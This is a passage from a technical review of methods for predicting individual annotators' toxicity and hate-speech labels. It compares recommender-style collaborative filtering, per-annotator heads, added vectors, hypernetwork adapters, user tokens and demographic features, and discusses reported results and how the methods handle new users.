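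In *Recommending new movies*, Pilászy and Tikk (2009) trained a system to convert a film's metadata (descriptive information about it) into factors, so that it could predict ratings for films nobody had rated. They found that ten ratings of a new film were more useful than its metadata. This result concerns new items and doesn't establish that ten ratings by a new user are more useful than that person's age and sex.

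#### Neural collaborative filtering

Neural collaborative filtering (He et al.) replaces the dot product with a neural network. It joins the user and item vectors end to end and passes them through several layers, which can in principle learn any way of combining them. The layers are essential because a single linear layer could only add a number for the user to a number for the item, as the biases already do.

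This does not solve cold start by itself, because the basic version identifies users and items only by number. He et al. suggest supplying descriptions of them instead. Their experiments used implicit feedback, which records whether a person interacted with an item, not how they judged it.

*Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (Rendle, Krichene and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison on the same data with more careful tuning of matrix factorisation, and the neural network's reported advantage over the dot product disappeared. Each system ranked 100 random items together with one that the user had actually chosen. On MovieLens, matrix factorisation placed the chosen item in the top ten 72.9% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the neural version. On Pinterest data, the figures were 89.0% and 87.8%. Rendle and colleagues also point out that the original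 neural results came from the training iteration that did best on the test set, which would have inflated them. A network can represent a dot product, but it needs a lot of data to learn one accurately, so its extra flexibility is most likely to do harm when data are sparse.

#### Training for missing users

Another approach trains the model to handle missing information. *DropoutNet* (Volkovs, Yu and Poutanen, 2017) gives a network both the latent factors and the descriptions of users and items, but randomly removes the factors from some training examples so that the network learns to predict from descriptions alone. A single model can then serve known users, new users and new items. One of the paper's official reviewers objected that making training resemble testing is common sense, but *Privacy Preserving Inference of Personalized Content for Out of Matrix Users* (2025) says that few methods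 had addressed cold start directly in training, and credits DropoutNet with state-of-the-art results.

The same method would suit a toxicity classifier with user embeddings. If training sometimes replaces the embedding with zeros, the model learns to predict from the text alone, and it can use this general prediction for a new user. A model trained only with real embeddings may behave unpredictably when given a blank or random one.

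MeLU (Meta-Learned User Preference Estimator) uses meta-learning to train initial parameters that a few ratings can adapt to each user. Its inputs are the user's attributes, such as age and occupation, and the item's features. According to *Deep Meta-learning in Recommendation Systems* (2022), for each user MeLU adapts the layers that estimate preference, while all users share the same embeddings. This limits how much of the model a few ratings can change.

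In *Diverse Preference Augmentation with Multiple Domains for Cold-start Recommendations* (2022), MeLU did well on book ratings but badly on sparser CD ratings, perhaps because it overfitted the training users. *Neural Interactive Collaborative Filtering* (2020) says that such methods take the support ratings as given, without considering how to choose them or whether users will put up with irrelevant items in the meantime.

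### What changes when the ratings are labels

The average film in the Netflix data had about 5,900 ratings, plenty for estimating its factors, but each comment in Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data has only five labels. A model with a bias and four factors for every annotator and every comment would have about 625,000 parameters to fit to 538,100 labels. A model can still work with more parameters than labels. Koren and colleagues' Netflix models had many more parameters than ratings and kept improving with up to 1,500 factors. But with five labels per comment, the penalty would have to be strong, and most predictions would stay close to the baseline.

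Kumar and colleagues' blocks of comments cause a further problem, because the average participant rated only about one and a half of them. The model can learn how the factors in different blocks relate only from people who rated more than one block. If two blocks have no annotators in common, the model could reverse the sign of every user and item factor in one block without changing any prediction inside it, because the two minus signs cancel. But this would reverse the factors' contribution to predictions for that block's annotators on the other block's comments.

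Using the text largely removes both difficulties. A model can calculate each comment's factors from the encoder's output as q_i = W·E(x_i), where E(x_i) is the text's vector and W is a matrix of weights that all comments share. With ten factors and an encoder that produces 768 numbers, W has 7,680 weights, while learning separate factors for all 107,620 comments would require more than a million. Every comment uses the same factors, whoever labelled it, and a new comment has factors before anyone labels it. The item bias also becomes a function of the text, which is an ordinary toxicity classifier.

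This gives a personal classifier that lies between a threshold and a full linear layer. A new user's support comments supply the rows of Q, the general classifier supplies the baseline, and the formula for p stays the same. The user's weights can differ from everyone else's only in the ten directions found to matter in other annotators' labels, so the user's 31 labels are used to estimate ten numbers, which they can do much more reliably than 769.

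Lowmanstone and colleagues tested 15 algorithms on labelling data, including neural collaborative filtering and a version of matrix factorisation. They note that collaborative filtering needs additional mechanisms to take in text. Some of the algorithms also need at least one training label for every text, which is impossible for a deployed filter.

Pilászy and Tikk's finding about new films is a poor guide to new comments, because metadata leave out most of what makes a film enjoyable, while the text of a comment is usually everything the annotator saw.

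Annotators also rarely choose what they label, so a model usually can't infer their preferences from the selection. Someone who rents six horror films, by contrast, has revealed a preference before rating any of them, and Koren and colleagues' model uses that information. But film ratings are a biased sample, because people mostly watch what they expect to like. Assigned comments avoid this bias, though it would return in a live filter that learned from the comments people chose to report.

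### Tests on hate speech and toxicity

In *What if Ground Truth is Subjective?*, Kanclerz, Gruza and colleagues (2022) tested a model close to this design, called HuBi-Medium. It learns 50 numbers for each annotator, multiplies them with a vector computed from the text, and passes the result to further layers. They compared it with three other models. The first used only the text. The second, HuBi-Formula, also used a measure of how far each annotator's labels typically differed from other people's, but it applied only one linear layer, so it could learn little more than a user bias. The third, UserId, put an identifier for the annotator in front of the text before a transformer encoded it.

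The experiments used an instance split, so most test users also appeared in the training data. In the table, the scores for Measuring Hate Speech are R², the percentage of the variation in ratings that a model explains, averaged over ten scales. The scores for Unhealthy Conversations are averaged over its eight labels.

| Model | Wikipedia aggression (macro F1) | Measuring Hate Speech (R²) | Unhealthy Conversations (macro F1) |
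|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 72.6 | 34.5 | 46.5 |
| HuBi-Formula (user bias) | 76.8 | 37.9 | 46.6 |
| HuBi-Medium (user factors) | 79.5 | 41.0 | 48.4 |
| UserId (identifier in the text) | 81.9 | 48.7 | 69.2 |

On the Wikipedia comments, HuBi-Formula gained 4.2 points over the text-only model, and HuBi-Medium gained a further 2.7. Roughly 60% of the improvement from user factors therefore came from knowing how readily each person sees aggression. Individual taste mattered too, but these annotators had given an average of 337 labels each, far more than a new user would.

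UserId had the highest average on every dataset, but it was also the only model whose encoder Kanclerz and colleagues trained further on the task. They kept the encoder fixed in the other three to save time, and say that training it would have improved all three. UserId's lead therefore may not mean that transformers are better than collaborative filtering at representing people. Without a text-only model whose encoder was also trained, it's impossible to tell how much of that lead came from knowing the annotator.

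The problem is most obvious on Unhealthy Conversations. Almost 80% of its comments are healthy, so a classifier that labelled every comment healthy would get a macro F1 of about 44 for that label. The text-only model with a fixed encoder scored 44.1, so it had apparently learned almost nothing. UserId's lead of more than 20 points on this dataset is probably due mainly to the extra training.

#### Topics as a common scale

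*AnnoBERT* (Yin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) borrows a different recommender method, collaborative topic regression, which finds topics in a collection of texts and scores each user's preference for each topic. Here, the scores reflect how readily an annotator sees hate in each topic. AnnoBERT represents each annotator with ten such scores and combines them with the text's vector from BERT.

On a collection of Reddit posts labelled for misogyny, AnnoBERT had a macro F1 of 69.3, compared with 66.3 for BERT alone. The score fell to 66.4 when Yin and colleagues replaced the topic numbers with embeddings learned from scratch, and to 65.7 when they replaced them with each annotator's raw list of past labels.

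The differences were much larger on Dynabench, a hate-speech dataset in which only one annotator labelled each text. AnnoBERT scored 76.2, the learned embeddings 64.8 and the raw lists 39.2. Because annotators had no texts in common, the lists mostly reflected how much each person had labelled. Topics made the annotators comparable without shared texts, as factors calculated from text should. However, BERT alone scored 76.0, so AnnoBERT's annotator vectors barely improved the score, while the other two kinds lowered it.

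AnnoBERT is weak evidence about personal prediction because it predicts the combined label for a text, not each person's label. The Reddit data also have only six annotators, and Dynabench has only 20. The Dynabench annotators wrote the texts to fool a classifier, so their labels may reveal little about how they react to other people's comments.

#### Annotator vectors against annotator descriptions

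Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, predicted individual ratings using Kumar and colleagues' data. They measured mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and actual ratings on the scale from 0 to 4.

Jaggi and colleagues' version of neural collaborative filtering gave each annotator a randomly initialised embedding, joined it to the text's vector from RoBERTa and passed both through four layers. They also tried dot products in place of joined vectors, and embeddings of different sizes. Collaborative filtering hardly reduced the error. The baseline, a RoBERTa model that received the annotator's details as part of its input, had an error of 0.81, and they report the best result for collaborative filtering as 0.79 in one place and 0.80 in another.

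Sparsity is a likely reason. The training set had about 28 labels per annotator, while each embedding in the better versions had at least 512 numbers, and Jaggi and colleagues mention no penalty that would pull the embeddings towards an average. Rendle and colleagues' results also suggest that, with so little data, a network would struggle to learn how the two vectors interact.

The other two approaches describe the annotator in words. The description can include their ratings of other comments, their demographics, and their survey answers, such as which sites they use and whether they have seen toxic comments. In the embedding approach, an OpenAI model turns the description and the new comment into a vector, and a small trained network predicts the rating from it. In the in-context approach, a language model (Mistral or GPT-3.5) receives the same information in its prompt and predicts the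 rating directly.

| Information about the annotator | Mistral, in context | GPT-3.5, in context | Small embedding model | Large embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (text only) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Demographics | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Survey answers | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Past ratings | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Past ratings and survey | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
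| Past ratings, survey and predicted demographics | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Past ratings, survey and true demographics | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The large embedding model had an error of 0.61 when given all the information, 19% lower than with text alone. This error matches the best earlier result on the data, which came from Jury Learning, a system that predicts how each member of a chosen panel of annotators would vote.

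Much of the 0.18-point advantage of descriptions over collaborative filtering comes from a better representation of the text. Even without any information about the annotator, the large embedding model had an error of 0.75, lower than collaborative filtering achieved with all its inputs. A fair comparison would add annotator factors, with suitable shrinkage, to the same embedding model.

The table includes the comparison for new users that Pilászy and Tikk's study lacks. In all four models, a person's past ratings reduced the error more than their demographics did. The annotators had typically rated 20 comments each, so even a fairly short history was more useful than knowing their age, race, gender and politics. Survey answers did as well as past ratings in three of the models.

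Jaggi and colleagues also tested whether survey answers could replace demographics. They trained a model to predict each annotator's demographics from their other information, then gave the rating models these predictions instead of the real demographics. In three of the four models, the errors were nearly as low as with the real demographics, even though many of the predictions were poor. The model that used survey answers predicted gender correctly 63% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing the most common answer. For LGBT status, it was correct 38% of the time, compared with 81% for the most common answer.

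However, those three models did as well or slightly better with past ratings and survey answers but no demographics. The guessed demographics added nothing, and the simpler interpretation is that demographics were barely needed once the other information was available. The large embedding model, which was the most accurate, is an exception. True demographics reduced its error from 0.69 to 0.61, while guessed demographics reduced it only to 0.66, less than half of the benefit.

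Even that may be partly noise. For the large model, adding survey answers to past ratings raised the error from 0.66 to 0.69, which is odd, since extra information would normally help. Jaggi and colleagues report no repeated runs or margins of error, so differences of a few hundredths may not mean much.

Jaggi and colleagues also don't say whether the annotators in the test set were absent from training. This matters a great deal for collaborative filtering, because an annotator without training labels has only a random embedding. A written description doesn't require the annotator to have training labels. If someone has just rated ten comments, those ratings can be added to the input without retraining, though Jaggi and colleagues did not test how accuracy changes with the number of ratings supplied.

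## Conditioning on identity: a separate part of the model for each known annotator

Much of the early work on predicting individual labels gave each annotator in the training data their own part of a neural network. All annotators share an encoder, and each annotator's identifier selects their personal parameters, which may be an output layer, a vector or a set of small changes to the encoder. The designs differ in how many parameters they store per person, how much other people's labels can inform those parameters, and whether they can represent someone who is strict about one kind of comment and lenient about another. These differences matter most for people with few labels, such as an annotator who has given only 14.

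### A head for each annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, put a separate output layer, or head, for each annotator on top of a shared BERT encoder. If e(x) is the text's vector of 768 numbers, the prediction for user u is

p(y | x, u) = softmax(W_u e(x) + b_u)

where softmax converts one score per class into probabilities that add up to one. For a yes-or-no label, a head has two rows of 768 weights and two constants, or 1,538 numbers. Only the difference between the rows affects the prediction, so 769 of them matter. Each label changes the shared encoder and the head of the person who gave it, but no other head.

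Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had many labels from each annotator. The 18 annotators of the Gab Hate Corpus, a collection of posts from the social network Gab, gave an average of 4,807 each. Their aim also differed from personal prediction. They scored a majority vote over all the heads against the majority label, and it matched or beat a classifier trained on majority labels in all seven tasks. The spread of the heads' answers also predicted disagreement over posts better than standard measures of model uncertainty did.

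Fourteen labels are barely enough to train an annotator's head. With a fixed encoder, they can change the head's weights in at most 14 of 769 directions. The weights keep their random starting values in the other directions because no penalty pulls them towards the population's weights. Adding such a penalty would be an obvious improvement. The untrained directions do limited harm because other people's labels train the encoder to separate offensive texts from inoffensive ones, and 14 labels may be enough to find the direction that separates them.

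### Adding a vector to the text

AART (Annotator Aware Representations for Texts), the system that Mokhberian and colleagues proposed as an alternative to heads, has one output layer for everybody. It represents each annotator as a vector f(u), as long as the text's vector, and adds the two together:

g(x, u) = e(x) + f(u)

The shared layer then classifies the sum. Each person has 768 parameters. The training loss has three parts:

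L = L_CE + λ Σ ‖f(u)‖ + α Σ L_C(u, v)

L_CE is the cross-entropy loss on individual labels. The second term penalises the length of each annotator's vector. This is a form of shrinkage: it pulls each vector towards zero, where the annotator would get the shared classifier's prediction. Mokhberian and colleagues chose λ from 0, 0.1 and 0.2 by search, so some of their models may have had no penalty.

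The third part is a contrastive loss, which compares annotators who labelled the same text. If u and v gave it the same label, the loss for the pair is

L_C(u, v) = −log [exp(−d(u, v)/τ) / Σ_k exp(−d(u, k)/τ)]

where d is the squared distance between two people's vectors, τ is a constant set to 0.07, and k runs over v and everyone who disagreed with u. Suppose v and a single dissenter are both at a squared distance of 0.07 from u. The loss is then 0.69. If the dissenter moves out to 0.14, it falls to 0.31. Training therefore moves people who agree closer together and people who disagree further apart.

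This gives the model more information about people with few labels. If five people labelled each text, someone's 14 labels can be compared with 56 labels from other people. However, two people also count as similar when they both label a harmless tweet harmless, even though nearly everyone would do the same.

The contrastive loss made little difference on two of the three datasets. On the third, the irony corpus, it raised the F1 averaged over annotators from 56.5 to 59.7, mainly by making training more reliable. The standard deviation over ten runs fell from 7.9 to 0.9 points.

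### What an added vector cannot represent

Mokhberian and colleagues describe AART's output layer as a single fully connected layer, and say that the same kind of layer in their baseline is linear. If AART's is linear too, the annotator's vector can only change how strict the person is overall. For a yes-or-no label, let w be the difference between the layer's weights for the two classes, and b the difference between its constants. The log-odds of "toxic" are then

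wᵀ(e(x) + f(u)) + b = [wᵀe(x) + b] + wᵀf(u)

= s(x) + c_u

The first term, s(x), is the same for every user, and the second, c_u, is the same for every text. The 768 personal parameters therefore affect predictions only through one number, which is equivalent to a personal threshold on a general toxicity score. Training the encoder further doesn't help, because e(x) stays the same for everyone. With five possible ratings instead of two, each person would have four such numbers, enough to represent a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale.

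The user in the earlier example objects to insults to religion but tolerates swearing. Suppose the shared score is 1.0 for a comment that swears and −0.5 for one that insults a religion, and the model flags a comment when its score plus c_u is above zero. c_u would have to be below −1.0 to leave the swearing unflagged and above 0.5 to flag the insult, which is impossible however many labels the user gives.

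What the model lacks is an interaction, a term that depends on the user and the text together. The simplest is the dot product from recommender systems:

s(x, u) = s(x) + c_u + p_uᵀW e(x)

If the two components of W e(x) measure swearing and religious insults, this user might have p_u = (−2, 1) and c_u = 0. The swearing comment would then score −1.0 and the religious insult 0.5, as required.

A non-linear layer after the addition can also produce an interaction. Suppose r(x) is 1 if the comment is a religious insult, r_u is 1 if the user objects to such insults, and both are 0 otherwise. If the layer computes max(0, r(x) + r_u − 1), the result is 1 only when the comment is a religious insult and the user objects to them. AART would need only one extra layer to pass the test. Separate heads already pass it, because each person has their own weight for every feature of the text.

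Mokhberian and colleagues also tried appending an annotator identifier to the text's vector: a list with a 1 in the annotator's position and 0 everywhere else. This did worse than adding a vector for the annotator to the text's vector. With a linear output layer, the two methods can represent the same predictions, so the difference must come from how well they train.

They added eight artificial annotators who always gave the majority label and eight who never did, and one of their plots shows the two groups' vectors far apart. That doesn't mean the model predicted the second group correctly. The contrastive loss could separate the groups by itself because they always disagree, but predicting the second group requires reversing the score, and again, adding a constant can't do that.

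The additive design's weakness is also an advantage when labels are scarce, because 14 labels are enough to estimate one number reasonably well but not to estimate 769 numbers.

### Early designs with an interaction

HuBi-Medium and UserId, the models from the previous section, came from a group at Wrocław University of Science and Technology and already included interactions between user and text. HuBi-Medium multiplies the user and text vectors, which amounts to a weighted dot product if the layer on top is linear. UserId gives each user a special token, such as "user_1", with its own learned vector of 768 numbers. The encoder's attention multiplies the vectors of different tokens together, so the user's token can affect how the model represents each word.

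In the group's earlier comparison, UserId's lead was hard to interpret because only its encoder had been trained further. Kocoń, Baran and Kanclerz trained the encoder in every model in *Multi-Modal Personalized Hate Speech Analysis using Differential Dataset Cartography*, and HuBi-Medium then had a higher macro F1 than UserId. On ratings of hate speech, macro F1 was 52.9 for the text-only model, 57.2 for UserId and 59.9 for HuBi-Medium. HuBi-Medium also had the highest macro F1 on the other four scales, though the personalised models did not differ significantly in accuracy.

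These users had an average of only 12.6 texts each in the training data, so a dozen texts can be enough to improve predictions for a known user. But they rated each text on five scales, which gives about 63 ratings per user. Kocoń and colleagues did not include a model with only a personal bias, so we can't tell from the results how much of the gain came from the interaction.

### Weights that depend on the text

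Deng and colleagues used two kinds of vector. The annotator embedding, E_a, is a vector of 768 numbers learned for each person. The annotation embedding, E_n, is the average of the vectors for the labels a person has given. The model learns one vector for each possible label, so E_n has no parameters specific to that person.

If someone has called nine of 14 tweets offensive, E_n is (9E_1 + 5E_0)/14, where E_1 and E_0 are the vectors for "offensive" and "not offensive". Because there are only two possible labels, the only information E_n contains about the person is the share of tweets they called offensive.

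The model multiplies each vector by a weight before adding it to the vector of the encoder's first token, which the classifier uses for its prediction. For the annotator embedding, the weight is

α_a = (W_s E_s)ᵀ(W_a E_a)

where E_s is the average of the text's token vectors and W_s and W_a are matrices that all annotators share. The weight for E_n has the same form. Because α_a depends on both the text and the annotator, it can be positive for religious insults and negative for swearing, so this design passes the test. Someone with 14 labels trains their own 768 numbers, while everybody's labels train the matrices.

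Deng and colleagues say that the additional parameters make up less than 1% of the model, but their formula gives about 2.9 million for the dataset with the most annotators, or nearly 3% of BERT's 110 million.

The way they compute E_n in training also has a flaw. To avoid giving the model the answer, they leave the current label out of the average. For the person above, the remaining labels are 8/13 offensive when the current label is "offensive" and 9/13 when it is not. A model given the annotator's identity could learn to infer the label from this difference, which disappears at test time. This may be why BERT was less accurate on a dataset of humour judgements with both vectors (53.9%) than with either one (56.7% and 58.2%). But using both worked best on sentiment ratings, where annotators had fewer labels and the flaw should have done more harm.

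Sentiment ratings also showed the largest improvement, with BERT's accuracy rising from 47.1% with the text alone to 64.6% with both vectors. Much of this gain probably comes from how people use a five-point scale. Always predicting each person's most common rating, without using the text, was right 49.5% of the time, more often than the text-only model. This baseline also beat the text-only model on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data, by 55.4% to 53.2%, while the model with both vectors scored 58.6%. An additive model could learn these rating habits, so its inability to represent taste may reduce its accuracy less than the hard case suggests.

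Deng and colleagues also tested a version of their method that added the vectors without weights. On sentiment, the weight raised the accuracy of the annotator embedding from 46.1% to 60.2%, but on MD-Agreement it lowered accuracy by about a point. The sentiment result may be weaker evidence for the interaction than it looks, because even an unweighted vector should have captured how each person uses the scale, yet it did no better than the text alone. With about 40 labels per person, three passes through the data and a very low learning rate, the vectors may hardly have moved from their random starting values, and the weight may have helped partly by magnifying them.

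### Generating adapters from an identifier

Ignatev and colleagues personalise the encoder itself. They freeze RoBERTa and change its weight matrices with low-rank adapters, which are pairs of thin matrices whose product is added to a larger one:

W_j′ = W_j + B_uj A_uj

Here j is the layer and u is the annotator. They used a rank of 2, so the adapter for a 768 by 768 matrix has 3,072 numbers instead of 589,824. Multiplying the text's vector by A_uj extracts two features of the text, and B_uj determines how the layer responds to them. Two features are just enough for an annotator who reacts separately to swearing and religion.

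Training a separate set of adapters for each person would take about 660,000 parameters per annotator, or 540 million for 819 annotators. Ignatev and colleagues instead use a hypernetwork, a network that produces another network's weights. It takes an annotator vector and a layer vector and outputs the adapter weights A_uj and B_uj. The hypernetwork has 5.9 million parameters for 819 annotators and 5.3 million for six, so each additional annotator adds roughly 740 parameters.

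Only the vector is specific to each annotator. If an annotator has given 14 labels, those labels train their vector, while the network that turns it into thousands of adapter weights is trained on everyone's labels. This is a strong form of partial pooling. Every B_uj starts close to zero, so all annotators begin with the same unmodified encoder.

The hypernetwork is slow to train, completing about 0.25 steps a second compared with four for an ordinary classifier. It is also sensitive to the training settings. On the irony corpus, a higher learning rate or less dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) often made it predict only the most common label.

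### How the designs compare

The table gives macro F1 for known annotators. Ignatev and colleagues followed the data-splitting procedure in Mokhberian and colleagues' paper and took the other systems' scores from that paper.

| | Majority-label classifier | Heads | AART | Hypernetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Averaged over annotators** | | | | |
| MD-Agreement | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.7 | 70.2 |
| Irony corpus | 58.6 | 57.3 | 59.7 | 53.2 |
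| Racial-bias corpus | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.1 | 73.8 |
| **Pooled over labels** | | | | |
| MD-Agreement | 72.0 | 74.2 | 77.4 | 78.1 |
| Irony corpus | 60.2 | 66.8 | 66.2 | 65.1 |
| Racial-bias corpus | 72.0 | 77.7 | 80.0 | 76.2 |

When every annotator counts equally, heads do worse than the majority-label classifier on all three datasets, mainly because they predict poorly for people with few labels. On MD-Agreement, the accuracy gap between the quarter of annotators with the fewest labels and everyone else is 14 percentage points for heads and six for AART. AART beats the majority-label classifier throughout, but on the irony corpus its lead in the average over annotators is only 1.1 points, which is within the variation between runs. The hypernetwork has the best average over annotators on two datasets and the worst on the third.

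Ignatev and colleagues attribute the majority-label classifier's strong performance to how often people agree. On MD-Agreement, the majority label matches about 83% of individual labels. A classifier trained on majority labels has an easier task, because each text has one consistent answer, and it is still usually right about individuals. A personal model can improve only on labels that differ from the majority, and it may get others wrong by misjudging the person. The hypernetwork's accuracy on MD-Agreement was 80.1%, below the maximum of about 83% for classifiers that use only the text.

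Hate is so rare in HS-Brexit that always answering "no hate" is right 86.9% of the time, which makes that baseline hard to beat on accuracy. With RoBERTa as the encoder, accuracy was 86.8% for the text-only model, 87.0% for Deng and colleagues' annotator embedding and 86.5% for the hypernetwork. The text-only model had the highest macro F1, at 64.6, compared with 60.4 for the annotator embedding and 58.3 for the hypernetwork.

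These six annotators had each labelled hundreds of training tweets, so a shortage of labels doesn't explain the result. The encoder and the amount of training seem to matter more. Deng and colleagues' annotator embedding raised macro F1 on HS-Brexit from 60.4 to 74.3 when used with a larger encoder, DeBERTa V3 large.

#### Heads against a user token

*Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues, 2024) compares a separate head for each annotator with a user token much like the Wrocław group's. The scores are macro F1 on individual labels from known annotators.

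| Dataset | Labels per annotator (average) | Text only | User token | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab Hate Corpus | 4,807 | 68.5 | 76.5 | 70.5 |
| GoEmotions (emotions) | 2,576 | 68.6 | 70.2 | 68.3 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse of chatbots) | 1,521 | 85.9 | 88.5 | 82.3 |
| HS-Brexit | 1,120 | 68.6 | 77.6 | 71.7 |
| ArMIS (misogyny, in Arabic) | 943 | 61.7 | 62.1 | 56.6 |
| MD-Agreement | 66 | 73.0 | 77.7 | 75.7 |
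| Social Chemistry (social norms) | 47 | 53.3 | 58.5 | 53.5 |

The user token did better than heads on every dataset, even the Gab Hate Corpus, where annotators had thousands of labels each, so sparse labels can't be the only problem with heads. Part of the difference may come from the encoder, since Sarumi and colleagues used BERT for the heads and a different model for the other two columns.

How the identifier is added to the text also matters. Deng and colleagues joined each annotator's ID number to the text as a string, and accuracy on MD-Agreement fell from 75.1% to 64.8%. An encoder may break such a string into pieces that many annotators share. Sarumi and colleagues instead gave each person a new token with its own vector, and F1 on the same tweets rose by 4.7 points. Orlikowski and colleagues found that including annotator numbers in the input also helped Llama 3, a large language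 model.

Sarumi and colleagues then trained models on thousands of subsets of the data to find out what personal modelling depends on. In datasets with up to 18 annotators, the improvement over the text-only model correlated more strongly with the number of labels per annotator (0.42) than with the number of annotators (0.16) or texts (0.18). On most datasets, the improvement levelled off after a couple of hundred labels per person. In datasets with more than 18 annotators, none of the three correlations was significant. The advice to collect more labels from each person is therefore well supported for small groups of annotators, but much less so for large ones.

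### What has followed

Heads, added vectors and HuBi models all date from before 2025. Later work has either shared parameters among similar people, as Belay and colleagues do with their clusters, or adapted a large language model to each person.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, train a separate low-rank adapter for each annotator on models with three or four billion parameters. Their data include each annotator's written explanations, which the adapted model must produce along with the labels. A second training stage teaches the model to prefer the target annotator's response to an item over another annotator's response to the same item. Fine-tuning captured individual behaviour better than putting up to 50 of the person's examples, or a summary of them, in the prompt, and the second stage improved the results further.

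This approach returns to a separate set of parameters for each annotator, which is practical here because each dataset has only four. In one of the two datasets, the second stage used only pairs in which both annotators had given the same label. That stage therefore mainly taught the model how each person explains their answers, and it provides only weak evidence about predicting labels.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether annotators could be identified from their responses. Given one label and its explanation, a classifier identified which of the four annotators had written it 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Given the average of 50 responses by the same person, it was right 96% of the time. Annotators did have individual habits, but these were hard to detect in a single response, even with an explanation.

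### Why an identity does not help with a new user

None of these designs can personalise predictions for a new user, who has no trained head or vector. Deng and colleagues tested this by training BERT on 70% of the annotators and evaluating it on the other 30%. The table compares BERT's accuracy with their annotator embedding to its accuracy with the text alone.

| Dataset | Known annotators: text only | Known: with embedding | New annotators: text only | New: with embedding |
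|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Agreement | 75.1 | 75.7 | 74.9 | 73.9 |
| GoEmotions | 63.0 | 70.0 | 62.9 | 62.0 |
| Humour | 54.3 | 58.2 | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| CommitmentBank (inference) | 40.8 | 44.2 | 40.8 | 40.3 |
| Sentiment | 47.1 | 60.2 | 43.9 | 40.8 |

The embedding improved accuracy for known annotators on all five datasets and reduced it for new annotators on all five. Deng and colleagues reasonably call the loss minimal on most of the datasets. On sentiment, the embedding raised accuracy by 13 points for known annotators and lowered it by three for new ones. Always predicting the most common rating would have been right 42.6% of the time for the new annotators, more often than the model with the embedding.

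A system can at least avoid this loss. In AART, giving a new user a vector of zeros produces the shared classifier's prediction. Ignatev and colleagues suggest starting from a classifier already trained on the task, so that switching off the adapters leaves a usable general model. They also suggest giving a new user the adapters of the most similar known annotator, with similarity perhaps judged by demographics, but they did not test this.

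The annotation embedding is a partial exception, because it is an average and needs no training for each person. The model could compute a new user's E_n as soon as they had labelled 14 comments. Deng and colleagues' experiment does not show whether this would work, because the new annotators in their test had no recorded labels to average. For a yes-or-no label, E_n would also capture only how often the person flags comments, not which ones.

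## Conditioning on personal features: demographics, surveys and past writing

A new user has no trained vector, but a system may know their age, their opinion of online abuse or what they have written before. If such features predict how people label, a classifier can personalise its predictions before the user has labelled anything. The argument for using them has three premises:

1. People who share a feature label more alike than people who don't.
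2. A model can learn how the feature relates to labels from the annotators in its training data.
3. The relation also holds for people who were absent from training.

The features can help a new user only if all three are true. Researchers have often shown that groups differ, or that features improve predictions for known annotators, but neither result is enough to show that the features help a new user.

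### Group averages and individual labels

Demographic groups label differently on some tasks. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, cite Goyal and colleagues, who found that LGBTQ annotators tended to rate homophobic content as more toxic, and Biester and colleagues, who found no significant differences between genders on four tasks. Xu and Jurgens conclude that the effect of identity depends on the task and is less consistent on tasks with little social content, such as judging whether two words are similar.

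Even when two groups clearly differ, knowing which group someone belongs to may not help much in predicting their behaviour. Inferring how an individual behaves from their group's average is called the ecological fallacy. Suppose women flag 35% of comments on average and men 25%, and flag rates across all people have the mean of 0.30 and standard deviation of 0.14 from the earlier shrinkage example. A study of 500 women and 500 men would almost certainly detect the ten-point gap, but gender would explain only 13% of the variance in people's flag rates (0.05²/0.138²). If you picked one man and one woman at random, the man would have the higher flag rate about 30% of the time.

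Gender would be even less useful for predicting a single label. If every comment had these flag rates, the best guess would be "not toxic" for both men and women, so accuracy would be 70% with or without gender as an input. Adding gender would reduce the cross-entropy loss, which also depends on the predicted probability, only from 0.611 to 0.605.

A group average is still a reasonable starting point for someone with no labels, since shrinkage can pull estimates towards it instead of the population average. In this example, knowing the user's gender reduces the typical error in their estimated flag rate from 0.138 to 0.129, while five of their own labels would reduce it to 0.113.

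### Jury Learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes the fullest case for using personal features. Its system predicts how each annotator in Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data would rate a new comment, and lets a moderator choose whose ratings count.

The model uses three kinds of embedding. The content embedding comes from BERTweet, an encoder pre-trained on tweets. Each annotator has an embedding of their own, and each group, such as women or conservatives, has one that all its members share. The model joins these end to end into one vector, x_0, and passes it to a Deep and Cross Network, a design from recommender systems. In the standard version, each cross layer computes

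x_(l+1) = x_0 ⊙ (W_l x_l + b_l) + x_l

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. The first layer can therefore multiply a number that measures religious insults in the comment by a number that marks religious annotators. This is the interaction that a simple added vector lacks. Each further layer multiplies by x_0 again, so the three layers that Gordon and colleagues used can combine up to four inputs. The deep part of the network is an ordinary stack of layers that can learn other combinations.

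Group embeddings are meant to help people with few labels. Most annotators rated about 20 comments, which is little data for training a personal embedding of 32 numbers. The embedding for women is trained on the labels of every woman in the training data, so a woman's own embedding only has to represent how she differs from what the model predicts for her groups. This is partial pooling towards groups instead of the whole population, although Gordon and colleagues don't mention a penalty that would keep the personal embedding small when someone has few labels.

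Gordon and colleagues tested their model on 5,000 new comments. A text-only classifier trained on aggregated labels had a mean absolute error of 0.90 on the scale from 0 to 4. Adding groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding annotator embeddings as well reduced it to 0.61. They did not test annotator embeddings without groups, so groups may add nothing once the model has an embedding for the individual annotator.

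The full model's errors were also more equal between Black and Asian annotators. Its error was 0.65 for Black annotators and 0.62 for Asian annotators, compared with 1.12 and 0.83 for the text-only classifier.

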